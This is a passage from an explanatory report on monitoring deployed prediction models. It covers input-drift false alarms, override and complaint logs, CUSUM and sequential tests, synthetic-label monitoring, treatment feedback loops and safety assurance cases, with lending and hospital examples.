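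None of the input monitors tracked the decline. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the work question never came close to detecting a change, and a check for unfamiliar combinations of answers never raised an alarm. A third monitor measured the distance between the old and new distributions of each input and raised an alarm if any of the 22 distances passed a threshold. This happened in 14 of the 21 rounds, including the starting point. Lafrance and colleagues call these alarms sporadic and attribute them to sampling noise. All 14 were false, since the inputs hadn't changed. Staff who received an alarm in two-thirds of rounds would soon ignore it.

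Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a monitor that uses outcomes and raises an alarm when precision drops by more than 0.05. At 300 cases a day, the whole simulation covered about five weeks.

| Delay before outcomes are known | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 |
| One week | Step 10 |
| One month | None during the simulation |
| One year | None during the simulation |

The last two results depend on the speed of the simulated decline. With a one-month delay, the first alarm would have come about a week after the simulation ended, which might be soon enough if a real decline took years. But treatment decisions can take many months to become known, and by then the system would have made thousands of worse predictions.

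The researchers designed the scenario to leave the inputs unchanged, so the input monitors could not have detected the decline. The simulation confirms the argument above, but doesn't show how often real declines happen this way.

Lafrance and colleagues recommend running such simulations before deployment to find which relationships a system depends on. Weakening the link with work interference by roughly a third lowered precision to below 0.7, while weakening the links for four other important inputs by as much as half did not. An owner could then ask clinicians to watch for that change in behaviour. The simulator assumes that no unmeasured fact affects several of the variables at once, so it can test links among recorded facts but could not represent something like the failing employer.

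### Alarms about harmless changes

Input monitors can also raise alarms when borrowers' actual risk hasn't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file to decide whom to send advertisements, each person gains an enquiry. The model then rates many people as riskier, although their ability to repay is the same. An influx of people desperate for credit could produce the same shift in the input, so someone has to find out why enquiries rose. In the case of the new lender, the model does need attention, because lenders using it will start turning away good borrowers.

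With very large samples, statistical tests also detect changes too small to matter. Suppose women used to make up 50.0% of a lender's applicants and now make up 50.2% of a sample of one million. A difference at least that large would arise by chance in only about one in 16,000 samples, but it would hardly affect any lending decision.

Testing many inputs multiplies the false alarms. If an analyst runs $m$ independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is

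$$1-0.95^m$$

If each input is tested independently for change at the 5% significance level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests is 68% for the 22 inputs of the mental-health classifier and 91% for a model with 48 inputs, such as Clalit's. A hospital that tested all 48 every week could expect about 125 false alarms a year.

False alarms can also mislead investigators. In 9 of the 21 rounds of the mental-health simulation, at least one input had a p-value of about 0.05 or less on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In 8 of those 9 rounds the input was age, which had nothing to do with the decline. An analyst who saw age flagged so often would probably have taken it seriously.

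The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 22 inputs, the p-value has to fall below 0.0023 instead of 0.05, which would have removed all nine of those alarms. The correction also makes the monitor less sensitive to real changes. With 48 inputs and a simple comparison of averages, a change in one input has to be about two-thirds larger than it would without the correction to have a 50% chance of being detected.

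An organisation could instead monitor only the system's output, such as the average predicted risk, which needs a single test. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that shifts in two inputs can cancel each other out. If one change makes applicants look safer and another makes them look riskier, the average may stay the same even though the population has changed considerably.

Seasonal changes also cause false alarms when a monitor compares every month with one fixed reference period. A hospital that uses July as its reference will get an alarm every winter. Software published by Fernández-Narro and colleagues measures how much each pair of months differs and plots the months on a map, with similar ones close together. A yearly cycle appears as a loop, while a lasting change appears as a jump to a new area. A person can learn to recognise the difference, but only after the system has run for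 a few years.

### Overrides as a warning signal

Staff may override a system's recommendation when they know a fact that the system doesn't receive. A rise in overrides can therefore be evidence that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has shifted, which input monitors miss.

Suppose a bank branch handles 200 applicants a month, all with the same credit score, and the model recommends lending to each of them. Ten work for the failing employer. Loan officers learn about the employer in 40% of those cases and refuse the loan, and they refuse 2% of the other applicants for unrelated reasons. That makes about 8 overrides a month. If the employer's share of applicants rises to 25%, overrides rise to 23 a month, but the population stability index stays at zero because the credit scores haven't changed.

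Something similar may have happened at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert that staff there received in the first half of 2023. One alert warned staff when a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of it rose sharply in April, mostly at one location.

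Al Wahsh and colleagues took the alert to a panel of more than 30 experts, who were unfamiliar with it. A technical group found no errors in the alert's logic and no recent changes to the software. The researchers then learned from interviews with clinical staff and managers that, at around the same time, the organisation had stopped requiring masks for everyone and now required them only around high-risk patients. Inspecting the software could not have revealed this policy change. The interviews also identified other factors, including the alert's design, so the new policy may not fully explain the rise.

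A change in the override rate is much more informative than its level. *Why do users override alerts?* reports that staff don't accept about 90% of clinical alerts. At Mayo, override rates averaged 95.3% for the three alerts with sharply rising overrides and 95.0% for the eight busiest stable ones. Al Wahsh and colleagues therefore looked for points where an alert's frequency at least doubled or halved. When overrides are this common, counting acceptances can also help. If the override rate rises from 95% to 98%, acceptances fall by more than half, from 50 to 20 per 1,000 alerts.

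### What to log and how to read a rise

An override is useful as evidence only if somebody can find out why it happened. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinicians' overrides into five types by cause. For each type, the table adds a change in conditions that could make it more common.

| Cause of the override | Example | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
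| The clinician knows a fact the system doesn't | A patient admits to not taking a medicine | An unrecorded fact has become more common |
| The clinician disagrees about the same facts | A doctor rejects a heart drug because of a high potassium level | The professional standard has moved |
| Practical constraints | No time to advise the patient at this visit | Staffing has changed |
| A local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The organisation has a new policy |
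| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Less experienced staff have joined |

The last type shows why a rise in overrides doesn't prove that the system is wrong. In an example from Singh and colleagues, 35 out of 50 doctors refer patients elsewhere because they are unsure how to start a recommended drug. A system that learned from those overrides would stop recommending a good treatment. Most of the bail judges did worse by overriding, which is another reason to interpret a rise cautiously.

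Singh and colleagues work for a company that develops such a system and have not yet published tests of their framework, but they propose a sensible record for each recommendation. It contains the facts the system had, what it recommended, whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected the advice, what the clinician did instead, who and where the clinician was, and how the patient fared later. An organisation should also store the system's version, so that it can tell the effects of a software update from those of a change in conditions.

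Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, and asking them for a reason often doesn't produce a useful one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. They typed a comment for less than 0.5%, and about two-thirds of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC", so only around one override in a thousand had a usable comment.

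Doctors wrote better comments about a narrower alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and typed 98 comments. Some wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, the kind of fact a system may lack. Language models now make it practical to summarise such comments in bulk, as *Why do users override alerts?* describes, but the summaries can't include reasons that doctors didn't type.

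When overrides rise, reviewers should first check whether the mix of cases has changed. Suppose staff override 10% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones. If complex cases go from 20% to 40% of the total, the override rate rises from 18% to 26%, even though staff override each kind of case as often as before. Reviewers should then break the figures down by site, unit and profession. A rise at one hospital suggests a local cause, such as a new policy or a new group of staff, while a rise everywhere on the same day suggests a software update. After that, reviewers need to talk to the people involved, as the researchers at Mayo did.

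The same reasoning applies when an AI "judge" grades another AI system's work and clinicians check a sample of its grades. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of how far clinicians' disagreement with the judge exceeds the expected level. It cautions that a rise in this total may come from a change in the judge, in the system it grades or in the mix of cases.

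Complaints are rarer than overrides but often include an explanation, which override logs lack. The Michigan nurses who complained about sepsis alerts, for example, could have explained why there were so many. A single complaint can also be enough to reveal a change, as when a laboratory technician reports a new test kit. Complaints are more useful if the organisation records the date, place and case, along with the rule or recommendation at issue. Fully automated decisions may have no staff to override them, so complaints and appeals from the people affected may be the only warning of this kind.

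### How deference keeps overrides low

Deference can keep overrides low, just as it can keep radiologists' agreement with a failing tool high. Suppose the loan officers in the bank example accept 90% of recommendations without looking into the applicant. When the employer got into trouble, the branch's overrides would then rise from about one a month to about two, instead of from 8 to 23, and nobody would notice the change.

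A low override rate can mean either that the system works well or that its users have stopped checking it. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, including a correct one for a heart drug. She would probably have accepted a wrong recommendation too, so her acceptance may not reflect agreement.

One reason to log who made each decision is that a few people may account for most overrides. A manager can then track their override rate separately, so that colleagues who accept almost every recommendation don't dilute it, and check whether those few are leaving or starting to accept more. A fall in overrides after an experienced loan officer retires may mean only that the branch has lost the person who knew which employers were in trouble.

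## Detecting lost accuracy once outcomes arrive

Overrides and complaints can suggest that a credit model has stopped working, but the lender has to wait until borrowers repay or default for direct evidence. Comparing those outcomes with the model's predictions can reveal changes in how the inputs relate to default, which input monitors miss. This happened when the failing employer's staff pushed the default rate from 5.3% to 10.5%. The lender still has to work out whether worse results reflect a real decline in the model's accuracy or just chance.

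### Calibration

If a credit model is well calibrated, about 10% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 10% risk will default. In general,

$$P(Y=1\mid \text{predicted risk}=p)=p$$

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk, so a lender that monitors nothing else can miss a rise in defaults. For example, a model might give 500 borrowers a 2% risk of default and another 500 a 10% risk, predicting 60 defaults in total. The economy then worsens, and 20 of the low-risk borrowers and 100 of the high-risk ones default. That is twice as many as predicted, yet the AUC rises slightly, from 0.68 to 0.69, because the ranking is still right.

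Totals can also mislead. If a model predicts 60 defaults, and 30 low-risk and 30 high-risk borrowers default, the total is correct even if the model predicted too few defaults in one group and too many in the other. Lenders therefore need to compare predictions with outcomes at each level of risk, and within any recorded group large enough to give a clear answer.

### How many outcomes a test needs

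Suppose the lender wants to tell a default rate of 5.3% from one of 10.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the change. For a test that looks only for an increase, the usual approximation is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.053 and $p_1$ is 0.105, and 1.645 and 1.282 cut off the top 5% and 10% of a normal curve. The formula gives about 215 loans. Among these, the lender would expect about 11 defaults at the old rate and 23 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 17. The exact false-alarm rate at 17 is 6.6%, so a strict 5% test needs slightly more loans. Smaller changes take far more data to detect, with about 4,600 loans needed to tell 5.3% from 6.3%.

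A branch that makes 200 loans a month reaches 215 in about five weeks. But if the lender judges default after a year, it has to wait until the last of those loans is a year old, about 13 months after the change. By then it has made about 2,600 loans using the wrong risk estimate, and about 135 more of them will default than the model predicted. A test that needed half as many loans would shorten the wait by only two to three weeks, so in this example getting outcomes sooner would help much more than improving the test.

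### The cumulative-sum chart

The calculation above assumes that the lender tests once. If it ran a separate test on each month's loans, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It would also ignore the evidence from earlier months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that E. S. Page developed for industry in 1954, adds up the evidence case by case:

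1. Choose the normal rate of bad outcomes, $c_0$, and a higher rate worth detecting, $c_A$.
2. Start a running total $X$ at zero.
3. After each outcome, add a score $W$, which is $\ln(c_A/c_0)$ for a bad outcome and $\ln\frac{1-c_A}{1-c_0}$ for a good one.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that $X_t=\max(0,\,X_{t-1}+W_t)$.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, $h$.

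With rates of 5.3% and 10.5%, each default adds 0.68 and each repaid loan subtracts 0.056.

| Outcomes, in order | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 loans repaid | 0 |
| 1 default | 0.68 |
| 5 loans repaid | 0.40 |
| 1 default | 1.08 |
| 20 loans repaid | 0 |

With a limit of 4.5, seven defaults in a row would raise the alarm, and so would ten among 51 loans. Without the floor at zero, a few good years would push the total so low that a later run of defaults would take a long time to bring it back up.

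Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the method to patients with different risks. They used 6,994 heart operations at a UK centre between 1992 and 1998. A formula fitted to the first two years put the risk of death within 30 days anywhere from 2.5% to 86%. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the score for a patient with predicted risk $p$ is

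$$W=\ln\frac{2}{1+p}\ \text{(died)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad W=\ln\frac{1}{1+p}\ \text{(survived)}$$

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67, while the death of a patient with a 54% risk adds 0.26 because it is less surprising.

Among the trainee surgeons' patients, 2.5% died, against 6.6% overall. An unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were unusually good and that an experienced surgeon was unusually poor. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on easy cases and the experienced surgeon on hard ones.

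With a limit of 4.5, the adjusted chart would raise a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at that centre. It would detect a doubling of the odds of death after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up actual minus expected deaths would take 485 patients at the same false-alarm rate. Lowering the limit would detect a decline sooner but raise more false alarms.

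In this example, the chart judges surgeons' results against the formula's predictions. An organisation can use the same chart to test a model's predictions, but an alarm shows only that outcomes and predictions no longer match. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent clinician review the deaths behind an alarm, partly to look for risk factors that the formula leaves out. They also warn that surgeons who rate their own patients' condition can inflate the predicted risk and so always seem to do better than predicted.

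Regulators are now adapting these charts to AI. Prathapan, a research fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration, presented a tool that uses an acceptable false-alarm rate to set the chart's parameters and estimate the detection delay. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tracked how often a model's results were negative in a test on breast images. They detected a large, sudden change in about 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. The rate of negative results is available immediately, but like other checks on a model's outputs, it can miss a relationship shift.

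### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some newer tests limit the probability of ever raising one, even if somebody checks after every case.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the model's error rate is above a tolerated level, $\theta$. The gambler starts with \$1, and after each case the money changes to

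$$M_t=M_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(\ell_t-\theta)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If the true rate is $\theta$ or lower, the bets are fair or losing ones, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this principle. Its alarm goes off when the money reaches $1/\delta$, and the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta$.

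For the lender, a bet of about 1.04 multiplies the money by 1.98 after each default and by 0.945 after each repayment. The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores, so the chart's total is the logarithm of the gambler's money, except that the chart's total has a floor. If the default rate has been 10.5% since the test began, the money reaches \$20 after about 150 loans on average.

The floor makes a large difference if the change comes later. Without it, a gambler who always makes the same bet typically has less than a millionth of a dollar after 1,000 loans at the normal rate, and would then need about 800 loans at the higher rate to get back to \$1. A gambler who bets very little while defaults look normal loses much less, so practical versions adjust the bets as evidence comes in.

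Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores harmless shifts. It uses the old cases to calculate a cautious upper limit, $U$, on the model's original error rate. It then updates a cautious lower limit, $L_t$, on the error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

The owner chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest increase that isn't worth acting on. Unlike Abraham Wald's classic sequential test, this one doesn't require the owner to know how outcomes are distributed before and after the change. It also allows conditions to drift gradually.

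The drawback is that the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. If defaults run at 5.3% for three years and then at 10.5%, the average after another year is only 6.6%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the average would not pass 7.3% until nearly two years after the change, even without label delay or statistical uncertainty. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The owner then has to consider the average time between false alarms, as with a CUSUM chart. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a method for detecting such changes, which on average detects more harmful changes sooner.

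### Ways to shorten the wait

Before the full year is up, a lender can use missed payments in the first three months as a proxy for default, because borrowers who miss one are more likely to default. Suppose 8% of borrowers miss an early payment and half of them default, while 1.4% of the others do. The overall default rate is then the usual 5.3%. If the share of borrowers who miss an early payment rises to 16%, the lender has good reason to worry about defaults nine months before the first loans are a year old.

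But the link between proxy and outcome can change. If the failing employer pays its staff in full until it closes in the sixth month, early misses stay at 8% while defaults double. Early misses can also rise without a rise in defaults, for example if a fault in the payment system makes thousands of reliable borrowers miss a payment. The lender needs loans that are at least a year old to check whether the proxy still predicts default.

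Another option is to have experts judge a random sample of recent cases without seeing the system's answers, which could sway them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. The sample also has to include cases that nobody flagged, since a system can't refer errors it doesn't recognise.

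Experts have time to review only a limited number of cases, so rare errors are hard to find. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of cases, a review of 100 random cases has a 37% chance of finding none. High overall agreement between a system and experts can also hide such errors. In a constructed example from the same paper, a checker grades 100 notes, passing five that clinicians call unsafe and flagging five that they call safe. It therefore agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 notes are unsafe, the checker has caught 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none.

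Reviewers who receive only the case file also lack any information the file omits. An underwriter who rereads the lender's applications will find the same credit scores the model used, and would have to phone some of the applicants to learn about the employer.

Language models can supply labels at much lower cost by reading later documents, such as a discharge summary that says whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. However, they make errors, and their error rates can change over time. Suppose a model finds 90% of true sepsis cases and wrongly labels 2% of the other patients as having sepsis. If the true sepsis rate is 5.3%, the measured rate will be 6.7%. If an update to the model raises the share of wrongly labelled patients from 2% to 5%, the measured rate will rise to 9.5% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

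Evidence on a related task suggests this is a practical concern. In an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes, changing only the instruction to the AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Reading a report for a diagnosis is probably easier than finding an omission, but doctors are more likely to order follow-up tests for patients the system flagged, so missed cases are less likely to have a report to read.

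### Correcting many synthetic labels with a few true ones

The prediction-powered monitor that Zhang and colleagues developed combines cheap labels with expensive ones. A second model, such as a language model, labels a large number of recent cases. Its answers are called synthetic labels. People supply true labels for a small number of other cases, which the second model labels too. The difference between its answers and the true ones shows how far off the synthetic labels are, and the monitor corrects for it:

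$$\text{error rate}=\eta\,\bar{s}_{\text{many}}+\bigl(\bar{t}_{\text{few}}-\eta\,\bar{s}_{\text{few}}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the system's error rate according to the synthetic labels, $\bar{t}$ is its error rate according to the true ones, and $\eta$ sets how much to rely on the synthetic labels. Suppose the error rate across 1,000 cases is 8% according to the synthetic labels. On 100 other cases, it is 7% according to the synthetic labels but 11% according to the true ones. With $\eta=1$, the estimate is 8% + (11% − 7%) = 12%.

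The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is, so the quality of the synthetic labels affects only the estimate's variance. Suppose there are 15 synthetic labels for every true one, and both kinds give the same error rate. If the errors measured with the two kinds of label have a correlation of 0.8, using the synthetic labels in full cuts the variance by more than half compared with using true labels alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it increases the variance slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust $\eta$ as the monitor runs, using recent cases to estimate the value that minimizes the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the best value would cut the variance by about a quarter.

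The monitor turns these estimates into the same kind of limits that Podkopaev and Ramdas use, with the same alarm rule. Its guarantee is

$$P(\text{any alarm, ever}\mid\text{average error never exceeds the tolerated level})\le\delta$$

This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels or the kind of shift, but it does require that, at each point in time, the cases with true labels come from the same population as the rest. If true labels take a year to arrive, they describe last year's borrowers, and using them to correct this year's synthetic labels would break the guarantee. An organisation using this method needs fewer true labels, but it still has to obtain a few promptly, for example through blind expert review.

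Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on image classification, question answering and a telecommunications task. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In the image test, they gradually added noise to small photographs, and a larger image model supplied the synthetic labels. In the question-answering test, a small language model answered questions from several sets, including medical ones, and the questions became harder from step 200. The table shows the average step at which each monitor raised its alarm.

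| Test | Average error passes the tolerated level | True labels only | True and synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The synthetic labels shortened the delay by about 20% for photographs and 12% for questions. A better labelling model shortened it more. On the question-answering test, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and an adjustable $\eta$, which cut the delay by about a third. With the weakest labelling model and a fixed $\eta$, it came at step 528, almost no sooner than with true labels alone. On the image test, synthetic labels based on the image model's own confidence brought the alarm forward slightly, from about step 790 to 760. A competing method that used no true labels after deployment raised no alarm during that test.

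These gains are useful but modest. The synthetic labels also bring a fixed penalty, because adding and subtracting them widens the range of values the estimate could take, and the guarantee has to cover the whole range. They speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to outweigh this. In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues also accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. Many hospitals would find that too high, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms. The shifts were artificial, though the labelling models were weaker than those available in late 2026.

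*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor, audit and document AI systems in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings.

### When treatment changes the outcome

If staff act on a warning and prevent the harm, the outcome no longer shows whether the warning was right. To check accuracy anyway, an organisation can leave some cases untreated, give more weight to the untreated cases it already has, or monitor only the untreated cases.

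The clearest way to measure risk without treatment is to leave a randomly chosen group, or holdout, untreated. In the earlier hospital example, 70 of 100 flagged patients would die without prompt treatment, which saves 50 of them. If the hospital randomly left 10 flagged patients on ordinary care, about 7 would die, matching the true 70% risk. But prompt treatment would have saved about 5 of those 7. And with only 10 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the hospital would learn very little about the risk.

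Few ethics committees would allow that. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* mentions a milder version, in which the hospital randomly withholds the model's recommendation where this is ethical, but doctors remain free to treat. This is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether the recommendation helps. A lender can do something similar by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. That costs the lender money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay.

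Weighting removes the need for a deliberate holdout. If doctors treat 95% of flagged patients, each untreated patient counts 20 times, once for themselves and 19 times for similar patients whose untreated outcome nobody saw. With only five untreated patients out of 100, one more or one fewer death changes the estimated death rate without treatment by 20 percentage points. The method also fails if some kinds of patient always get treatment, which becomes more likely as the model improves and doctors trust it more. Worse, doctors may have left those five untreated because they looked well at the bedside. How they looked is part of $U$, so weights calculated from $X$ can't correct for it.

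*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* proposes monitoring calibration only among untreated patients, without weights. Its CUSUM chart tests whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the same rate of bad outcomes. This works if doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts. It can also work if they use unrecorded facts consistently. For example, if untreated patients are always a little healthier than their records suggest, the measured risk might always be 3 points too low, but the chart could still detect a rise. In simulations, the chart was up to 30% less likely to detect a decline if doctors changed how they used an unrecorded fact just as the model got worse.

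The paper applies the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Patients who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs counted as untreated. The chart would have raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggests that the change began in May. Someone would still have had to find the cause, because the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave these drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health.

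Monitoring only untreated patients works worst for high-risk patients, for whom monitoring matters most. If doctors treat nearly everyone above a 50% risk, the hospital has almost no untreated high-risk patients to monitor. In the simulations, changes that mainly affected this group took a long time to detect.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several of these approaches in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Doctors could respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of those appointments was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for all patients, but only because the model's measured accuracy had already dropped when doctors began acting on its predictions. In other cases it was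 among the slowest.

Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, who were less common without random assignment, but slowed it when the risk changed for those without one. Among the monitors that handled the problem correctly, the most powerful tested whether the predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It needed no weights and worked about as well with or without random assignment. However, it can raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never accurate. Without random assignment, it also assumes that doctors' decisions don't depend on unrecorded facts that affect the outcome.

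### When the correct answer is an expert's opinion

All these methods compare the system's output with an answer treated as correct. For a loan, that answer is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. For a bone-age reading, a treatment plan or a legal argument, it is usually another expert's opinion, so the monitor measures how closely the system agrees with the experts the organisation currently consults.

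*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged whether an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement counted as correct. The paper recommends that reviewers settle disagreements about matters of fact, such as whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care. For disagreements that are partly a matter of judgement, such as whether a note is complete enough, it recommends that the organisation keep each opinion and report whether the system falls within the experts' range.

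A fall in agreement can also have several causes. Suppose a system used to agree with a hospital's specialists in 92% of cases and now agrees in 84%. The system may suit the new patients less well, the specialists may have adopted a new guideline, or stricter colleagues may have joined the panel. The hospital can narrow this down by asking today's specialists to relabel some old cases without seeing the original labels. If the new labels often differ from the originals, the standard or the panel has probably changed. If they mostly match, the change in patients is a more likely cause.

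Relabelling cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share. If every specialist believes in a treatment that doesn't work, a system that recommends it will agree with them, and a system that stops recommending it will seem to have got worse. A hospital can find such a mistake only by checking the specialists' answers against what happened to patients, even if that information comes late and covers only some of them. In law, there may be no separate outcome to check, because a ruling of the highest court settles what the law is for the courts below. Agreeing with that court is close to what it means to be right, at least until it overrules itself.

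## Assurance cases: stating the conditions a system depends on

A hospital can't monitor everything, so somebody has to decide which changes would make a system unsafe and what result would stop its use. An assurance case is a document that records those decisions and the reasons for trusting the system. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines it as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulations and standards in nuclear energy, air-traffic control and medical devices already require safety cases.

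### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Imagine a tool that suggests how urgently each adult arriving at an emergency department needs care, based on age, main complaint and vital signs. An assurance case for it would have five kinds of content:

- The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this tool is acceptably safe for triage nurses to use with adults in this emergency department".
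- The evidence might be a silent trial on 4,000 patients, 200 of whom needed intensive care within a day. The tool rated 4 of the 200 as low urgency, and the nurses rated 7 of them that way.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Missed emergencies are the main danger, the tool missed fewer than the nurses did, and a nurse still makes the final decision.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for example that next winter's patients will resemble those in the trial.
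- A defeater is a fact that would undercut the argument. The trial may have left out patients who spoke no English, or the difference between 4 and 7 may be chance, as it easily could be.

A gap in the evidence can be a defeater even if nothing shows that the tool is dangerous. If the trial left out patients who spoke no English, for example, the hospital has no evidence about how the tool works for them.

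The words "in this emergency department" are part of the claim, because the argument holds only in the setting it describes. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in a standard notation, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles and a diamond under any unfinished branch. The method also works for claims beyond safety. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) uses it to argue that a tool for predicting high blood pressure in diabetic patients is fair.

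### York's method for machine learning

A written rule can be checked against its specification, but a trained model has no specification beyond its data. Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS to deal with this, and published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each of which adds a branch to the safety case:

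1. Describe the wider system, its setting and the ways the model could contribute to harm.
2. Turn these into requirements the team can measure, such as a maximum rate of missed cases.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model, and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Test the model on data that the developers haven't used.
6. Install it, check that it still meets the requirements, and monitor it in use.

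Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has to recognise British road signs. The training images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that don't appear on British roads. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. They also test how much fog the detector can tolerate. If it fails above a certain density, the safety claim holds only where fog stays below that density. Such limits are operating conditions, the stated circumstances in which a system has been shown to work.

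In the sixth stage, the team keeps a log of deployment assumptions and monitors them in two ways. Online monitoring checks whether the model still meets its requirements. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the organisation or its surroundings that make those requirements out of date. Systems that encode expert judgement need both, because a model can keep meeting its old requirements after a guideline has changed.

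One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. The early stages were difficult because clinicians, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for language models. Their open questions include how to build monitors that show whether the original evidence still holds.

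Later work tries to fill some of these gaps. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the argument from the model to the whole system around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines how developers of the most advanced AI systems use safety cases. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses why arguments about autonomous AI remain uncertain. It identifies extensions to conventional methods, but claims only that combining them may narrow the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems.

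Other researchers connect the argument to live data. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires indicators that keep testing the safety case after release. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes attaching each monitor to a particular claim, so that an alarm can weaken or reopen that claim. Such links seem rare in practice. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most research on monitoring AI agents describes local safeguards without linking them to requirements and auditable records.

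### A prostate cancer tool in NHS hospitals

Paige Prostate analyses images of biopsy tissue and marks areas that look cancerous. It already had regulatory approval when three NHS trusts in England began to evaluate it. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for its use at one of these trusts.

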